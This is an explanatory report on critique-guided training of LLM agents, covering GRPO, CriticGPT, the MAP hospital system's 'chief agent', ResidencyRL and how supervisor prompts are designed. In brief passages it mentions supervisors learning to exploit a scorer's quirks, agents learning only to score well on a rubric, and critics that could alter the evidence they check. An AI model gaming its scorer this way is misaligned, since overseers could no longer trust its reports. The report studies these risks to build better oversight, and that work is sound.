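# Training LLM agents under a supervisory "chief" agent: how it is done and whether it makes them more reliable

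## What a supervisory agent does, and the training terms needed to follow it

A supervisory agent is a language model that checks another language model's work and writes back what is wrong with it. Developers use it to catch mistakes before an answer goes out and to train the other model to make fewer of them. The term "chief agent" comes from MAP, a hospital decision system published in 2026. Most research papers use the term "critic model", and call training "critique-guided" when the other model learns from the criticism.

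*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of the exchange. Asked to summarise the setting of a short story about a king, the model first answers that it takes place in a medieval kingdom. But the narrator ends the story by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve", and the critique points out that the answer should mention a video game. The second answer changes the setting to a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft and is otherwise nearly the same.

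### The roles

The worker is the model that does the task (papers also call it the actor, policy or generator), and the supervisor is the model that checks its work. The supervisor writes a critique, which, unlike a score alone, identifies a fault and may suggest how to proceed. The worker reads the critique and makes a new attempt, called a revision. A guideline is a written standard that the supervisor checks the work against, such as a clinical guideline or a test's scoring rubric.

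The story example barely needs a guideline, because the supervisor can judge from the passage alone. Supervising agents, which are models that act over many steps, such as clicking through a website or running a search, usually takes more guidance. In *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor receives the task, a record of the worker's actions and their results, the official score and the scoring rules. It must accept the score as final and reply with at most two short suggestions. The worker then restarts the task with those suggestions attached.

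The worker and supervisor can be the same network. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to answer, criticise and revise, so their system is also an example of self-critique.

A supervisor also differs from an orchestrator, the program or model in a multi-agent system that splits a job into parts and assigns them to agents. An orchestrator doesn't have to check whether the returned parts are correct. Some systems use one model both to assign work and to check it, but in this report only the checking counts as supervision.

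### How a model learns from feedback

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its parameters, usually billions of numbers, determine how likely each possible next token is. Training means changing those numbers. A frozen model is one whose parameters stay fixed.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of training relevant here. The developer collects examples of good answers and adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce them, token by token. In a system with a supervisor, the examples might be successful revisions.

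In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying things rather than copying examples. It receives a number called a reward for what it tries, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat earns 1 point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds it learns to heat the room when it is cold, because doing so earns points. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy, which is why so many papers call the worker "the policy".

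A language model often gets one reward at the end of a task, for example for giving the right final answer or buying the correct product. This is an outcome reward. A process reward scores an individual step or action along the way. Process rewards locate mistakes more precisely, but someone or something has to judge each step. Lambert also cautions that a step labeled "correct" does not necessarily lead anywhere useful.

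Both kinds of reward are numbers. An agent that receives a zero for failing a forty-step task learns only that it failed, and must try many more times to find out why. Li and colleagues say they added written critiques for this reason.

### GRPO and the group-relative advantage

Much of the work on critique-guided training uses one reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, and the method grades each answer against the others. If $G$ answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of answer $i$ is

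$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Take four answers of which one is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those figures. Two brakes keep the change small. Clipping cancels any further push on a token once its probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction, and a penalty grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

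If all four answers fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant in its version of the formula to prevent division by zero.) If a supervisor's critique leads to even one successful revision, and that revision counts in the group, the rewards differ and the model can learn from the question again.

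Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies rare results. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. If only one of the 64 is right, it gets an advantage of about 7.9, whereas if half are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1. Some researchers drop the division because of this bias. Lambert notes that dropping it weakens the signal from hard questions that the model solves only occasionally.

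GRPO also works with process rewards. It normalises the step scores in the same way, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. A low score on the third step therefore reduces the total for tokens in steps one to three, but doesn't affect tokens in the fourth.

With scores alone and no written critiques, GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Comparing a supervised worker with an untrained one therefore proves little about the supervisor. A fair comparison is with a worker that had the same reinforcement learning without the critiques.

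"Critic" can mean two things here. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used it for the value function, an extra network trained in an older method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The value function predicts how much reward is still to come from each point in the text, and PPO measures the actual result against that prediction, whereas GRPO compares answers within a group. The value function outputs only a number, such as 0.62, which doesn't show what to revise. A supervisory critic is a language model that writes feedback in sentences. GRPO has no value function, so people describe it as having no critic, but Li and colleagues use it to train a critic of the second kind.

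### Retrieval, and when the supervisor is present

A system can also improve through retrieval, without any change to its parameters. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the task and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The improvement depends on the collection and is lost if the collection is deleted. In one of the test environments that Li and colleagues use, for example, the agent has to search for, read and combine evidence over several turns to answer a question. For supervision, the collection might hold guidelines, so that the supervisor can consult the relevant one, or old critiques, so that the worker can see what went wrong last time on a similar case.

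Developers also have to decide when to use the supervisor. If they use it only during training, it adds computation only then. Li and colleagues report that training took 11% to 25% longer than with plain GRPO, depending on the environment. The worker then runs without the supervisor, so it benefits only from what it learned in training. If developers use the supervisor only after training, the worker's weights can stay frozen, but checking each answer takes extra computation, and a mistaken critique can make an answer worse before it reaches the user. Some systems use the supervisor in both periods.

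If the supervisor is present during a test, the score measures how well the supervisor and worker perform together. Readers can easily mistake that score for evidence that the worker itself improved, which only a test without the supervisor can show.

### Why a second model might help at all

The usual argument for adding a supervisor, even one no more capable than the worker, is that checking can be easier than doing. Saunders and colleagues describe this as the difference between recognising errors and avoiding them, and draw an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. In one of their test tasks, the worker must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a long logical formula holds, which may take a lot of searching. The supervisor can refute a wrong answer by naming just one clause that fails.

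Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, measured the gap between judging a solution and producing one. They used a simulated mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner, and the mouse tended to learn to run to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The supervisor was GPT-4 Turbo, which read the mazes as grids of digits. It was shown 100 mazes, each with a path drawn through it, and judged correctly in 77% of cases whether the path reached the cheese. When asked to solve 50 mazes itself, it solved 10%, all of which needed three moves or fewer.

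The two percentages are not directly comparable. Half of the 100 paths reached the cheese, so guessing whether a path did would have scored 50%, while guessing a route through a maze scores close to 0%. A judge that knew the answer in 54 cases and flipped a coin for the rest would also average 77%. Correcting for guessing makes the gap smaller but does not eliminate it.

The feedback was still good enough to train on. GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of the mouse's runs, and the researchers used its preferences to train a reward model (a network that predicts a score), which they then used to train the mouse. In most of the training set-ups, the mouse became better at finding cheese in unfamiliar places. It did not improve when the cheese had hardly moved during training, because going to the corner and going to the cheese were then almost the same. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and the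 mouse was a small game-playing network trained on preferences rather than written critiques, so the study is best taken as an early demonstration that a model can usefully supervise a task it cannot do.

However, a model that can tell an answer is flawed may not be able to say what the flaw is. Saunders and colleagues measured both abilities and found that explaining flaws seemed to lag behind detecting them, with no clear sign that the gap narrowed in larger models. They also found that critiques helped only the larger models revise their answers, and that generating several rewrites without a critique and keeping the best looked at least as good for similar computation. A supervisor therefore has to improve results more than repeated attempts would, as well as doing better than no supervisor.

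### Critics built for human readers

The first critics of this kind wrote critiques for people to read. Training from human feedback depends on raters noticing what is wrong with an answer, and researchers expected this to fail as answers grew longer and more specialized. Scalable oversight is the field that works on this problem. Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, showed raters eight model-written critiques alongside each summary, and the raters found about 50% more flaws than without them. The researchers also had people write summaries with a well-hidden flaw. Raters found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The share of their criticisms that held up was about the same either way (71% and 73%), so the raters were not just accepting whatever the model suggested.

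Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code with a model called CriticGPT. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, a reward model learned to predict their rankings, and CriticGPT was trained against that reward model with PPO. The inserted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Without them, raters agreed less about which critique was better, and the resulting critics were worse.

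Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example. But it also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This was partly because they could delete comments they did not believe, which no one does when a worker agent learns directly from the critique.

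McAleese and colleagues did not train a worker on the improved ratings. They judged the ideal test, comparing code-writing models trained with and without the critic's help, too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but noted that this could fail if the critic brought consistent biases of its own into the ratings. Other work, such as that of Li and colleagues, gives the critique directly to the worker instead of to a human rater, so researchers can measure what the worker learns.

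## A worked case: the chief agent in a hospital decision system

The term "chief agent" comes from MAP (Multi-Agent Inpatient Pathways), a hospital system. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) designed it to make three decisions about a patient: which unit should admit them, what kind of disease they have and what kind of treatment they need. A different agent makes each decision, and a chief agent criticises the three agents' reasoning during training.

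The researchers also built the benchmark. It contains 51,274 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each case includes demographic details, a medical history and radiology reports. They kept only each patient's first visit so that no patient could appear in both the training and test data. They set aside 1,000 cases for testing and used the rest for training.

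### How a patient moves through the system

The triage agent picks one of nine hospital units. The *MAP* preprint (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes its handling of a patient with a large blood clot in the lungs and an old heart attack on file. Meditron-70B, a medical language model run for comparison, put weight on the old heart attack and chose a cardiac unit. MAP's triage agent noted that a scan ruled out a new heart attack, and chose the medical intensive care unit.

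The diagnosis agent then reads the triage result and the patient's records, reasons step by step, and picks from 17 broad disease categories. Last, the treatment agent reads the other two agents' outputs and picks from 16 options, such as "neurosurgery treatment" or "general medical treatment". These options are closer to hospital services than to prescriptions.

Every message between agents has three fields. "Context" summarises the task and the conversation so far, "thinking" holds the agent's reasoning, and "answer" gives its decision in standard medical terms with a code from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. The thinking field allows the chief to point to the step where the reasoning went wrong, whereas if it saw only an answer such as "diseases of the respiratory system", it could only agree or disagree.

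### What the chief checks

The chief has access to a collection of real patient cases and medical guidelines, including those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. It checks whether enough evidence supports a diagnosis, whether the diagnosis agrees with the guidelines, and whether the agent followed standard diagnostic procedure. It writes down any fault it finds.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, the radiology report mentions a nodule, or small lump, in the lung, and the diagnosis agent ignores it. The chief replies that the nodule seems relevant and that the agent left it out of its reasoning. The chief doesn't name a disease, so the diagnosis agent still has to work out what the nodule means.

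That example concerns evidence, and the article gives none for guidelines or procedure. The procedure check is the hardest to picture, because MAP's agents have little procedure to follow beyond the order in which they reason. They receive a finished set of records and can't examine the patient or request a test.

The scope of the chief's job is also a little unclear. Chen and colleagues say in their overview that the chief judges triage, diagnosis and treatment, but their detailed description covers only diagnosis. *Evaluation and Enhancement of Large Language Models for In-Patient Diagnostic Support* describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same system, in which each department has its own chief.

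All four agents run on LLaMA3-8B, a small open model from 2024, so the chief is no more capable than the agents it corrects. Any advantage has to come from its instructions, its documents and the fact that checking can be easier than doing. The nodule critique fits that last idea, because the chief only has to notice that the reasoning leaves out something in the radiology report, which is much easier than making the diagnosis.

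### What training changes

Chen and colleagues freeze the language models and train only the retrieval module, which selects past cases and guidelines for the agent to read along with the patient's record. The module turns the record and each document into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), then selects the ten documents whose vectors are closest in direction to the record's.

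During training, the error in the language model's output passes back through the frozen model and adjusts the retriever. Chen and colleagues don't give a formula for this step. A common way of doing it is to treat the retriever's similarity scores as probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} p_\theta(d \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, d)$$

Here $x$ is the patient's record, $y$ is the correct output, and $d$ is a retrieved document. The retriever, with parameters $\theta$, sets each document's weight, and the frozen language model assigns a probability to the correct output given that document. Suppose two documents each have a weight of 0.5, and the model gives the correct output a probability of 0.8 with one and 0.2 with the other. Training shifts weight towards the more helpful document. Chen and colleagues describe a similar aim in the preprint. They want the system to filter out cases that resemble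 the patient's in wording but don't help with the diagnosis.

The chief takes part only in training, so the three clinical agents work without it when the researchers test MAP. Since the language models never change, any lasting benefit from the chief has to be in the retrieval module, either in its parameters or in the documents it searches.

That restricts what the system can learn from criticism. After the nodule critique, the retriever could learn to fetch cases involving nodules whenever a scan mentions one. But it could not train the diagnosis agent to go through every finding before answering; it could only fetch documents that happen to show such reasoning.

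Chen and colleagues also don't explain how a critique affects the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The chief doesn't need to supply the correct diagnosis, because it is already in the hospital record. In the formula, a critique could change $y$ if the model were trained to produce the agent's revised reasoning, add to the documents $d$ if the researchers stored the corrected reasoning in the collection, or change $x$ if they put the critique in the prompt.

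Putting the critique in the prompt might even hinder the retriever's training. If the chief has already told the diagnosis agent about the nodule, the agent has less need of a document about nodules, and the retriever gets less training in finding one. During testing, the retriever has to work without the critique. If the agent revises its answer but nothing from the exchange enters the loss or the collection, the chief has no lasting effect.

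### The accuracy figures

On the 1,000 test cases, MAP got 78.10% of diagnoses right, compared with 49.30% for the unmodified LLaMA3-8B and 63.00% for a version fine-tuned on the training cases. The researchers also tested the systems on 150 records from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, with no further training for MAP. Bilingual clinicians checked the machine translations of the records into English, and two senior clinicians from the hospital assigned the labels.

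| System | Boston, 1,000 cases | Shanghai, 150 cases |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 49.30% | 52.67% |
| HuatuoGPT2-13B (medical model) | 53.00% | 68.67% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical model) | 55.80% | 72.00% |
| LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned | 63.00% | 75.33% |
| MAP | 78.10% | 80.67% |

MAP scores highest in both columns, but its lead over the fine-tuned model is 15.1 points in Boston and only 5.3 in Shanghai. The Shanghai lead is eight patients (121 correct against 113). If the two results came from separate groups of 150 patients, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 9 points.

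Both systems saw the same patients, however, so the number of cases on which they disagreed matters more, and Chen and colleagues report only the totals. If MAP corrected eight of the fine-tuned model's mistakes and made no new ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it corrected sixteen and made eight new ones, chance would be quite plausible.

Every system in the table did better in Shanghai than in Boston, including the two that had learned from Boston records. The Shanghai cases may be easier, or their labels cleaner. Chen and colleagues also report an oddly low specificity, 54.50%, for the unmodified LLaMA3-8B on the Shanghai cases. Specificity is the share of patients without a disease for whom the model leaves that disease out. A model that names at most three of 17 categories leaves out at least 14 for every patient, so its average specificity should be above 80%. Either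 they calculated the measure in an unusual way or the figures contain a mistake.

The comparison also leaves out the strongest models. The rules of the MIMIC-IV database prohibit sending its data to outside services such as OpenAI's, so the researchers used models they could run themselves. The closest competitor may be LLaMA3-70B, a larger relative of MAP's base model. A figure caption gives its score as 68.08%. That can't be a single score on 1,000 cases, because it would mean 680.8 correct answers, but it could be an average over several runs.

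### How much of the gain belongs to the chief

The fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B is a better baseline than the unmodified one because it was trained on the same hospital's cases. But MAP also has the retrieval module and a "record review" module that discards parts of the medical history unrelated to the radiology report, and it was trained with a chief. Its 15.1-point lead could come from any of these three differences.

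Retrieval could account for much of it. The collection contains real patient cases, and the retriever picks the ten documents most similar to the new patient's record. If the retrieved cases include their diagnoses, the agent can do well by picking the most common diagnosis. This is nearest-neighbour classification, which needs no supervisor. This explanation would also fit the smaller lead in Shanghai, where past cases from Boston should be less useful, although easier cases in Shanghai could also narrow the lead.

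The record review module could explain one of the improvements that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, without any involvement from the chief. The patient's chest X-ray suggested bleeding in the lungs, and her medical history included hepatitis B from a blood transfusion. The unmodified LLaMA3-8B based its answer on the hepatitis and gave "certain infectious and parasitic diseases". MAP's reasoning was that the history had no direct connection with the bleeding. To separate out unrelated history, the record review module scores how closely each item relates to the radiology report and treats anything below 0.1 as irrelevant.

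To measure each module's effect, the researchers ran ablations, removing one module at a time and measuring the results again. Their charts cover eight measures for each of the three tasks, and they report consistent improvements "in most scenarios". They don't state in the text how many points of diagnostic accuracy the chief adds. Their significance tests, with p-values below 0.001, compare the whole of MAP with other medical models, so they don't isolate the chief's effect either.

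If two systems each get about 78% right on separate sets of 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.78 \times 0.22 / 1000}$, or 1.85 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.6 points. If removing the chief lowers accuracy by less than that, the drop could be due to chance. Testing both versions on the same patients would be more sensitive. For example, if the versions disagreed on only 60 of the 1,000 cases, the margin would be about 1.5 points. Training also involves some randomness, so the researchers would ideally train each version several times.

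Even a clear gain in diagnosis might not carry over to the whole pathway from triage to treatment. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that excellent individual agents don't necessarily make an excellent system when separate agents gather information, interpret it and propose diagnoses. Chen and colleagues score triage, diagnosis and treatment separately, and the fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B got 63.20%, 63.00% and 71.50%. If its errors were independent, it would get all three right for only about 28% of patients. Errors are rarely independent, and in MAP the later agents read the earlier agents' answers, so an early mistake can spread. A chief that caught mistakes at triage might help more than the diagnosis score shows, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often MAP gets all three tasks right for the same patient.

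### What counts as a correct diagnosis

The researchers grouped 1,298 disease labels into the 17 categories. One category covers all circulatory diseases and another covers all tumours, so an agent can be counted as correct without identifying the disease. Two categories are called "Symptoms, signs, and abnormal clinical and laboratory findings", with and without the words "not elsewhere classified". Chen and colleagues explain that one is for findings that nobody has yet diagnosed, and the other is for well-documented findings that don't yet belong to a specific disease. Two careful doctors could easily choose differently. MAP had an error rate of about 35% in the "not elsewhere classified" category.

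Hospitals also categorize diseases differently. MAP's scheme puts severe pneumonia under respiratory disease, but the researchers found that the Shanghai doctors often treated it as an infection. An agent could assess such a patient correctly and still be marked wrong.

The agents can give up to three answers, so the scoring is more generous than a single accuracy figure suggests. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues also report taking the three highest-priority diagnoses from each patient's record, but they don't specify in either version which matches count as correct. Three random guesses from the 17 categories would succeed 18% of the time if only the main diagnosis counts, and 46% of the time if any of three different recorded categories counts. The second rate is close to the 49.30% that the unmodified LLaMA3-8B achieved.

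Answer format could also affect the scores. In the case of bleeding in the lungs, the unmodified LLaMA3-8B gave one category and Meditron-70B gave four. A model that gives one answer when it could give three has two fewer chances to be right. Fine-tuning, or a prompt with worked examples, could raise its score just by teaching it to give all three.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the same database and warned about models that use diagnostic codes as inputs, because hospitals often don't finalise the codes until after discharge. A model that predicts deaths in hospital, for instance, looks better than it is if its inputs include a code for cardiac arrest. MAP uses the codes as the answers, so it doesn't have that fault. But its "correct" diagnosis is the one the hospital filed at the end, which may not be what a doctor could have known at admission.

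Chen and colleagues say they included only information available up to the first visit. In the lung case, though, the patient already has a breathing tube, and the X-ray report compares her condition with an earlier image, so the agent is reading a report from the middle of her hospital stay. That makes the task easier than diagnosing a new arrival, both for the systems with a chief and for those without one.

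### The comparison with doctors

Chen and colleagues gave 100 of the test cases to three board-certified clinicians with 5, 10 and 15 years of experience. The clinicians saw the same notes as the models and ranked their three most likely diagnoses. According to the article, MAP's accuracy was 9% above the clinicians'.

MAP's lead over the doctors was 10% to 12% in the preprint and 2% to 4% in the article, *Evaluation and Enhancement of Large Language Models for In-Patient Diagnostic Support*. The system may have changed between the two versions, but its accuracy on the 1,000 cases stayed at 78.10%, and the researchers don't explain why its lead fell.

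With 100 cases, the unpaired margin of error is about 11 points. Here too the doctors and MAP saw the same cases, so a paired test could detect a smaller difference, and the researchers reported a p-value of 0.0067 in the preprint. But one of the three clinicians almost matched MAP on another measure, an index of agreement with the recorded diagnosis where 1 is perfect. MAP scored 0.81, and the clinicians scored 0.80, 0.67 and 0.68. A figure caption in the article mentions only the two lower clinician scores.

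The comparison also favours MAP because its developers had about 50,000 training cases from the same hospital, sorted into the same categories, while the doctors received instructions and descriptions of the labels. MAP therefore had far more opportunity to learn how that hospital codes its patients, which has little to do with medicine. Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that high accuracy on a fixed set of labels doesn't amount to better clinical reasoning than a doctor's, which is a sensible reading of the result and a much smaller claim than outperforming doctors. They recommend MAP for jobs such as assigning billing codes and planning resources.

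### Two other ways to train a medical agent

AMIE, a Google system for medical conversations, has a critic whose feedback is easier to trace. Tao Tu and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025. A language model plays a doctor talking to a simulated patient, and the same model, with different instructions, critiques the doctor's performance. The doctor then repeats the consultation with those comments in its prompt. The researchers add the improved conversations to the data for the next round of fine-tuning, so the criticism changes the model's parameters, whereas the language model's parameters in MAP are frozen.

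In tests with people playing the patients, AMIE matched primary care physicians at taking a history, communicating and reaching a diagnosis. These tests evaluated the whole system, so measuring the critic's contribution would require comparing AMIE with a version fine-tuned on the first-attempt conversations.

Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) argue in *ResidencyRL* that this style of training, which supervises individual turns, can't teach an agent when to stop asking questions and start investigating, or how to reach a diagnosis efficiently. "Can't" seems too strong, since a good transcript does show when the doctor moves on, but imitating it doesn't tell the agent whether that was the right moment. ResidencyRL, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, therefore rewards complete consultations, which can run to 60 messages and eight uses of software tools.

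One of its simulated patients, Wendi, shows why the whole conversation matters. She is 33, her lips have been swelling since last night, and she suspects an allergy. She is polite but says little. If the agent asks about medication, she mentions "a blood pressure pill", and she gives its name only if asked. Some common blood pressure drugs can cause this kind of swelling, and an agent that settles on an allergy after two questions will never find out whether she is taking one.

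The researchers generated about 57,000 cases, some with patients who are deliberately difficult or try to manipulate the agent. An automated grader scores each consultation against a rubric covering diagnosis, management, thoroughness of screening, communication, documentation and style, with penalties for safety failures. The researchers used GRPO to train the agent, which started as Gemini 3.5 Flash, on those scores. Like MAP's chief, the grader checks work against a written standard, but it produces a reward instead of a critique.

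In the adversarial cases, the share of diagnoses scoring at least 4 out of 5 rose from 81.0% to 88.0%, and the agent missed 31% fewer "red flags", the warning signs of a dangerous condition. An agent trained on a rubric might learn only to score well on it, so the judgment of people outside its training is stronger evidence. Board-certified clinicians compared the trained and untrained agents on 97 cases without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained one in 85.

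Both agents in that comparison used the same supporting software, so the preference reflects the model's training. MAP's chief needs the same kind of comparison. The ResidencyRL result doesn't show whether written criticism based on the same rubric would have taught the agent more than the scores did.

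## Writing the supervisor's guidelines and the form of its feedback

Chen and colleagues give only one example of the chief agent's critiques, the one about the lung nodule, and it doesn't show how to instruct a supervisor to write similar ones. Other researchers have published their supervisors' prompts, which differ on basic matters such as whether the supervisor should know the right answer and whether it should propose a fix.

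An invented case makes the differences easier to see. An online shop's customer-service agent works under this returns rule:

> Refund an item if the customer asks to return it within 30 days of delivery. From day 31 to day 60, offer store credit. After day 60, decline. Take the delivery date from the order record.

On 14 June a customer asks to return a kettle that arrived "about three weeks ago". The agent opens the order record, which shows delivery on 2 May, but reasons that three weeks is less than 30 days and offers a full refund. The kettle arrived 43 days ago, so the agent should have offered store credit.

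### What the supervisor can see

A supervisor that is given only the refund offer can't detect that anything is wrong. If it is also given the agent's reasoning, it can detect that the date came from the customer. If it is given the tool outputs too, it can find 2 May in them and count the days.

A supervisor that sees only part of an agent's work can also mistake missing information for a fault. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), the prompt for judges that see only the outcome includes the warning "Not being able to see the steps is not evidence of a failure".

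Researchers disagree about whether to show the supervisor the agent's reasoning. MAP's chief reads it, but *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tells its supervisor to judge only messages to the customer and tool calls. That would be enough to catch the kettle mistake, because the offer itself breaks the rule. But if the kettle had arrived on 24 May, the same careless reasoning would have led to a correct offer, and this supervisor would not have flagged the reasoning.

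Their supervisor sees information that the worker never sees, including the correct actions for the task, the scoring criteria and the hidden script that the simulated customer follows. To measure how much this information helps, Zeng and colleagues had a supervisor, Gemma 4 31B, criticise and correct three smaller models' attempts at airline and retail tasks. They fine-tuned each model on the results and tested it without the supervisor on 60 new tasks. They then repeated the process in three variations: without the extra information, with a minimal prompt instead of detailed instructions on what counts as an error, and with both changes.

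| Worker | Before training | Full supervisor | No extra information | Minimal prompt | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 46.6% | 34.2% | 40.1% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 52.1% | 44.7% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

Removing the extra information lowered performance by 7.5 points on average, and removing the detailed instructions lowered it by 2.7. Collecting reference answers is therefore probably a better use of a developer's time than polishing the prompt. Developers rarely have reference answers for live requests, though, so this advantage mostly applies during training. A supervisor given the reference answer can also reveal it to the agent, a problem called answer leakage.

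In ECHO, the training method from *No More Stale Feedback*, the supervisor sees the official score and has to accept it. This keeps it from talking the worker out of an answer that earned full marks. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the scoring is noisy or biased, the supervisor may learn to tailor its feedback to the scorer's quirks instead of finding real faults.

### Turning guidelines into checks

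The kettle rule is easy to check because it includes numbers and a source for the date. Hospital policies are longer and less tidy. *DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned such policies into a set of rules for supervising a diagnostic agent. Each rule has a definition with clear thresholds, a severity class (red for urgent, green for routine) and a note on whether a physician must step in. The rules cover dangers, such as high potassium with changes on a heart tracing, and actions beyond the agent's authority, such as starting a prescription.

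At each step, a ranking model compares the agent's reasoning, its answers and any new test results with the rule set and selects the ten closest rules. The supervisor, GPT-4o, then receives a prompt containing the facts about the patient and the current goal, the ten rules written as short tests, and instructions for deciding whether the situation is red. If the laboratory reports a potassium level of 6.8 mmol/L, for example, the supervisor can compare it with a threshold in the rules. If the verdict is red, the agent stops and a physician takes over. The ranking step is a weak point because the supervisor can't apply a rule that the ranking model didn't select.

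Xu and colleagues tested the supervisor on 500 simulated cases, into which they had inserted dangers. It caught 98.59% of the dangerous cases, and 92.47% of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common danger is. If half the test cases were dangerous, the supervisor raised a false alarm on about 8% of the safe ones. With the same error rates, only about 39% of alarms would be correct in a hospital where one patient in twenty was in danger. The supervisor also checks for danger rather than accuracy, so it would not flag a wrong but harmless diagnosis.

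Another approach is to check one rule at a time. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge receives a single rubric item per call, explains whether the answer meets it, and then gives a yes or no. If the item has several requirements, the answer must meet them all, but it doesn't need to include every example introduced by "such as". Checking rules separately keeps the judge from skipping one in a long list, but it requires a separate call for each rule.

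Rules also need to be ranked by importance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that failed an agent's contract review for missing a stray semicolon, even though the agent had flagged an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal.

Once a rule has a threshold, ordinary code can often apply it. For example, a few lines of code could subtract 2 May from 14 June, and a customer's arguments couldn't change the result. PROCTOR, Wahi's system for improving an agent's written instructions, runs mechanical checks on a proposed change before a language model reviews it, and the model can't overrule a rejection. The model judges what code can't, such as whether a new instruction will generalise or fits only one example.

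### Letting the supervisor investigate

If the shop's agent had never opened the order record, its supervisor would have had to look up the date or trust the customer too. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that can look things up. In one of their environments, AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and the critic works in a copy of the apps restored to their state at the step under review.

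The researchers tell the critic to stop pursuing the original task and check the agent's work against the current state of the apps. The critic can take as many steps as it needs, but must "only read; change nothing". Otherwise it could alter the evidence it was checking, for example by issuing a refund and then finding one on the record. It reports on requirements, truthfulness, anything blocking the task, and the problem itself. It ends with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", and adds one corrected next step if the verdict is "incorrect".

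An advisor that looked nothing up helped the agent more than this careful critic did when the researchers used the same method to choose when each would intervene. The advisor read the agent's last 40 steps and a note on mistakes the agent had made in other tasks. It then wrote a one-sentence diagnosis and recommended the next one to three actions. The comparison doesn't prove that investigating is useless, because the advisor's message also included the note, which the agent could consult for the rest of the task. But a developer shouldn't assume that the extra lookups will be worth making.

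### The fields of a critique

A structured critique of the refund offer might have five fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Place | The step where you work out how long ago the kettle arrived |
| Guideline | Take the delivery date from the order record |
| Evidence | You used the customer's "about three weeks ago", although the record you opened contains a delivery date |
| Verdict | Incorrect |
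| Next step | Count the days from the recorded date and apply the returns rule again |

The verdict comes after the evidence because a language model writes in order, and if it gives the verdict first, it may then produce reasons to defend it. Wahi tested this with a judge that rated the quality of 54 code repositories. Four rewrites of the judge's instructions failed to raise its exact agreement with the reference scores above the original 46.3%, and the last of them scored 42.6%. Moving the explanation ahead of the score, with the rubric unchanged, raised agreement to 51.9%. This is weak evidence, because the gain is only five repositories over the last rewrite and three over the original prompt, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54. But reordering the fields takes almost no effort, and ECHO's prompt also asks for reasoning before feedback.

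An error is harder to locate when it is an omission. In *trajectory-judge*, a judge that could see every step detected 44 runs in which the agent had stopped too early. The correct label was the last step the agent had taken. The judge chose that step 6 times and the missing next step 18 times. In the other 20, it chose an earlier step or a step number that didn't exist. The instructions should therefore specify where to record an omission.

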